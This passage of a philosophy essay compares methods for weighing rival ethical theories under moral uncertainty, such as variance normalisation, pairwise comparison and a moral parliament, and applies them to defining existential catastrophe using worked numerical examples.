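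A safety-focused option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best feasible future and a 5% chance of extinction. An upside-focused option has a 70% chance of the best feasible future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The last two columns of the table give the expected value of each option if the dystopia is the worst feasible future.

| View | Best feasible future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Worst feasible future | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option |
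|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bounds | 1 | 0.0001 | 0 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Ceiling and floor | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Ceiling only | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999.3 |

If we set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, the safety-focused option averages about 0.53 and the upside-focused option about −333. The −333 comes almost entirely from the −10,000 entry. If we instead make the distance from the worst feasible future to the best equal on all three views, that entry loses most of its influence, and the upside-focused option has a slightly higher average than the safety-focused one.

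Moorhouse and MacAskill reject both methods because they depend on the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On the unbounded view, the best feasible future became better in proportion. If we fix its value at 1, every smaller good counts for less, and the unbounded view has less than a billionth of its former influence on decisions about, say, a single city. It seems absurd that a discovery about distant galaxies should reduce the view's influence on such decisions.

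MacAskill and colleagues object to equal ranges for another reason. Suppose a woman is 99% confident in a utilitarian view on which the worst possible act is to force ten billion people to live in agony, and 1% confident in an absolutist view on which every act is either permissible or absolutely wrong, and lying is absolutely wrong. Equal ranges make a lie on the absolutist view as bad as forcing ten billion people to live in agony on the utilitarian one, so she would have to tell the truth to a murderer looking for her family, even though she gives the absolutist view only 1%.

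They prefer variance normalisation, which uses all of a theory's values, not only the two extremes. Variance is the average squared distance of the values from their mean. The method rescales the theories so that they all have the same variance, with the aim of giving equally likely theories equal influence. MacAskill and colleagues defend it by imagining someone who has no idea how to divide probability among the theories. If that person becomes very slightly more confident in one theory, the expected improvement in their decisions, as measured by that theory, is the same whichever theory it is. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, variance normalisation makes the two options almost equally attractive, with the safety-focused one just ahead.

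To calculate a variance, we have to decide how much each possible outcome counts. Without these weights, we could change a theory's influence by describing one outcome as two, for example by treating pulling a lever to the left and pulling it to the right as separate acts. We also have to decide which outcomes to include. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively include only the options in the decision at hand, partly because nobody can survey every conceivable option. But then adding or removing an option can change which of the others is best. That would be very awkward in a definition of existential catastrophe, because whether a takeover counted as one could depend on which other options were being considered. Forethought favours using one normalisation for all decisions.

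A deeper problem is that equal influence can be the wrong aim. One utilitarian might count only humans, while another counts all sentient creatures. Presumably they value a human life equally, and the second thinks more is at stake in a world full of animals. A rule that equalises variance has to scale down the second view as a whole, so human lives count for less on that view than on the first. For this reason, MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance normalisation only where there is no fact about how two theories compare.

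### Comparing theories through what they share

The two utilitarians suggest another method, looking at the content of the theories. Moorhouse and MacAskill do this for their three views, one pair at a time. On both the unbounded view and the view with only a ceiling, bad things add up without limit, so the two views plausibly assign the same value to the worst feasible future. Making those values equal requires multiplying the unbounded view's numbers by 10,000. The two bounded views plausibly assign the same values to good futures, so their numbers stay as they are. The safety-focused option then averages about 167 and the upside-focused option about 1,667, which reverses the original order.

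The unbounded view now dominates. Even if it were only 1% likely, and the view with both a ceiling and a floor 99% likely, the upside-focused option would still score higher, 60.6 to 5.8. MacAskill and colleagues accept this kind of result. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Nobody would have said that this disaster must be less bad than it seemed because it dominated the calculation. MacAskill and colleagues admit that tiny probabilities of enormous stakes pose a serious problem, especially if some theory makes an act infinitely wrong, but they think it is a problem for decision theory in general.

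In a footnote, Forethought suggests a way to resist the unbounded view's dominance. If we didn't yet know what the universe was like, people who held that view would most want influence in universes where far more value was possible than in ours. They might trade away nearly all their influence in our universe to get it.

The pairwise method seems promising for theories of welfare, because pleasure is on most objective lists. MacAskill and colleagues describe Abel, who isn't sure whether pleasure is valuable, or accomplishment, or both. He is sure how he would weigh them if both were valuable, and he uses that exchange rate to compare a theory on which only pleasure is valuable with one on which only accomplishment is. This seems reasonable. In the four-futures example, the objective list theorist valued the bliss machines at 5, entirely for their pleasure. If pleasure is worth the same on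 hedonism, the machines are worth 5 on hedonism too, so we divide all the hedonist's numbers by 20. The gift of the stars then destroys 55% of the average expected value.

But someone could become a hedonist in two ways. They might decide that friendship and knowledge were never worth anything, which leaves the value of pleasure unchanged. Or they might decide that everything they had valued in friendship and knowledge was really the pleasure, which makes pleasure worth much more than they had thought. MacAskill and colleagues discuss a similar case about family and strangers. They conclude that the two routes lead to different theories, one with higher stakes than the other, and they would divide probability between them. Suppose we do the same here, with a 50% chance of dividing the hedonist's numbers by 20 and a 50% chance of multiplying them by 10. On average we multiply them by about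 5, and the gift of the stars becomes a gain of 66%. Uncertainty about the scale therefore tends to favour the version with the higher stakes.

The table shows the result for the gift under each rule, assuming the three theories are equally likely. The two variance figures differ only in the weight given to each of the four futures.

| How we fix the scale | Average expected value |
|---|---|
| Best future and extinction equally far apart on every theory | 13% lost |
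| The same, with hedonism's stakes ten times larger | 100% gained |
| Immediate extinction equally bad on every theory | 17% gained |
| Equal variance, counting the four futures equally | 14% lost |
| Equal variance, counting each future by its original probability | 8% lost |
| Pleasure worth the same on hedonism and the objective list | 55% lost |

### Doing without a common scale

We could instead follow whichever theory seems most likely to be true. This gives a definite answer for every event, but the answer depends on how we divide up the theories. Suppose hedonism is 40% likely, the objective list theory 35% and desire theory 25%. We would then follow hedonism, on which the gift of the stars is one of the best things that has ever happened. But hedonists disagree about what pleasure is. If we split hedonism into two versions at 20% each, the objective list theory becomes the most likely,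 even though hedonism as a whole is still 40% likely. On the objective list theory, the gift destroys 82% of expected value.

We can avoid that by asking which option is most likely to be right. The gift is bad on theories with a combined probability of 60%, so we should oppose it however we sort the theories. But this rule ignores how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a doctor who isn't sure whether a chimpanzee's welfare matters. One treatment is permissible if it doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does. For another, the reverse is true, and a third is slightly wrong either way. The third looks like the sensible choice, even though the doctor is certain it isn't the right one.

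A further difficulty, from Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, is that someone who always follows their favourite theory can make a series of choices that is worse in expectation than the opposite choices, according to every theory they think might be true. The same can happen to someone who always chooses the option most likely to be right, or who uses variance normalisation. This is a good reason to look for real comparisons between theories, where they exist.

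A moral parliament, an idea developed by Bostrom and Ord, leaves more room for compromise. Each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote. Suppose hedonists and objective list theorists have equal numbers of delegates and must divide the stars between bliss machines and rich human lives. If the machines get a share *s*, and the value of each use is proportional to its share, the division is worth 10 + 90*s* to the hedonists and 100 − 95*s* to the objective list theorists. John Nash proposed choosing the bargain that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they get if talks fail. If failure means extinction, worth 0 to both, the machines get about 47% of the stars. Multiplying the values the hedonists assign by ten doesn't change this share.

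Averaging almost never leads to a division like this. As long as value grows in proportion to the share, giving all the stars to one use produces the highest average, and the scale determines which use that is. But the bargain depends on what happens if talks fail. If humans would then keep all the stars, the objective list theorists have no reason to give up any.

Alternatively, we could call one outcome better than another only if it is better on every theory we take seriously, and refuse to compare them when the theories conflict. MacAskill and colleagues consider a related rule for theories that leave some comparisons unsettled. They would fill the gaps in every coherent way and rank one option above another only if it comes out ahead each time. Refusing to compare suits people who think there is no exchange rate between pleasure and accomplishment, but it will often leave them without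 an answer.

If every theory implies that survival is good, all these methods recommend preventing the pandemic. They can disagree once we include a theory on which the future is worse than nothing. Rozendal argues that uncertainty between the total view and asymmetric views makes it hard to value even a single possible future. Suppose survival is worth +1 on a view with an 80% probability and −1 on a view with a 20% probability. The weighted average is +0.6, but it becomes negative if the second view's stakes are more than four times as large as the first's. If we follow the most probable theory, we prevent extinction. In the parliament, the pessimistic delegates would lose the vote but might trade their support for stronger protection against suffering. If we require agreement among all the theories, we can't say that extinction would be bad.

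The methods disagree much sooner about a flawed future in which humanity survives. The strong world government in *Beyond Existential Risk*, which gives up some freedom to prevent extinction, was worth +0.01 to a hedonist and −0.19 to an objective list theorist. If we give the future without this government the same value on both theories, averaging favours the government only if hedonism is more than 95% likely. If we follow the more probable theory, hedonism only needs to be more than 50% likely. If we require the theories to agree, we get no answer. In a parliament, even a majority of hedonists might agree to block the government, because they gain little from it and could ask for something they wanted more in return.

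### Whether "value" could mean the average

The averaging method might seem to rescue the open definition of existential catastrophe by taking "value" to mean the average of the values that all credible theories assign, weighted by each theory's probability. People could then calculate the loss without choosing one theory, and someone who rejected hedonism could still accept the definition. Bargaining and voting wouldn't work here, because they produce decisions rather than the expected values that Greaves's test requires.

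Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition already builds in uncertainty by averaging over possible outcomes. Averaging over theories as well extends the same idea, and it fits Bostrom's view that something can be an existential risk because it *might* be very bad.

But the average is a poor account of what "value" means. Bostrom's genie is as much a problem for this definition as for one that names a single theory, because under it a wish for the highest average could not go wrong, even if the true theory was one we had thought unlikely. The meaning of "value" would also change whenever somebody read a good argument. If each theory's best future is scored at 100 and the other two theories are equally likely, the gift of the stars changes from a loss to a gain once hedonism is more than 41% likely. A person whose confidence in hedonism rose from a third to a half would naturally say that they had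 been wrong about the gift, not that it had been bad and had since become good.

It is better to treat the average as an estimate. The open definition can refer to whatever is in fact valuable, and the average can be our best guess at how much of it an event would destroy. People who think value depends on our attitudes may instead see the average as a compromise among things they care about. They could then set the scale by asking how much of one thing they would give up for another, though their answers would probably differ.

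Treating the average as an estimate doesn't settle which theories to include or how likely each one is. Some views, such as the Asymmetry, don't assign each future a single number, so we can't include them in the average. Two analysts who agree on the theories, the probabilities and every fact can still disagree about how to put the theories on a common scale. If one assumes that pleasure is worth the same on hedonism and the objective list, and the other thinks hedonism's stakes are ten times larger, the first will find that the gift of the stars destroys 55% of expected value, and the second will find that the gift doubles expected value. With a threshold of 50%, the first would call the gift an existential catastrophe and the second an existential eucatastrophe.
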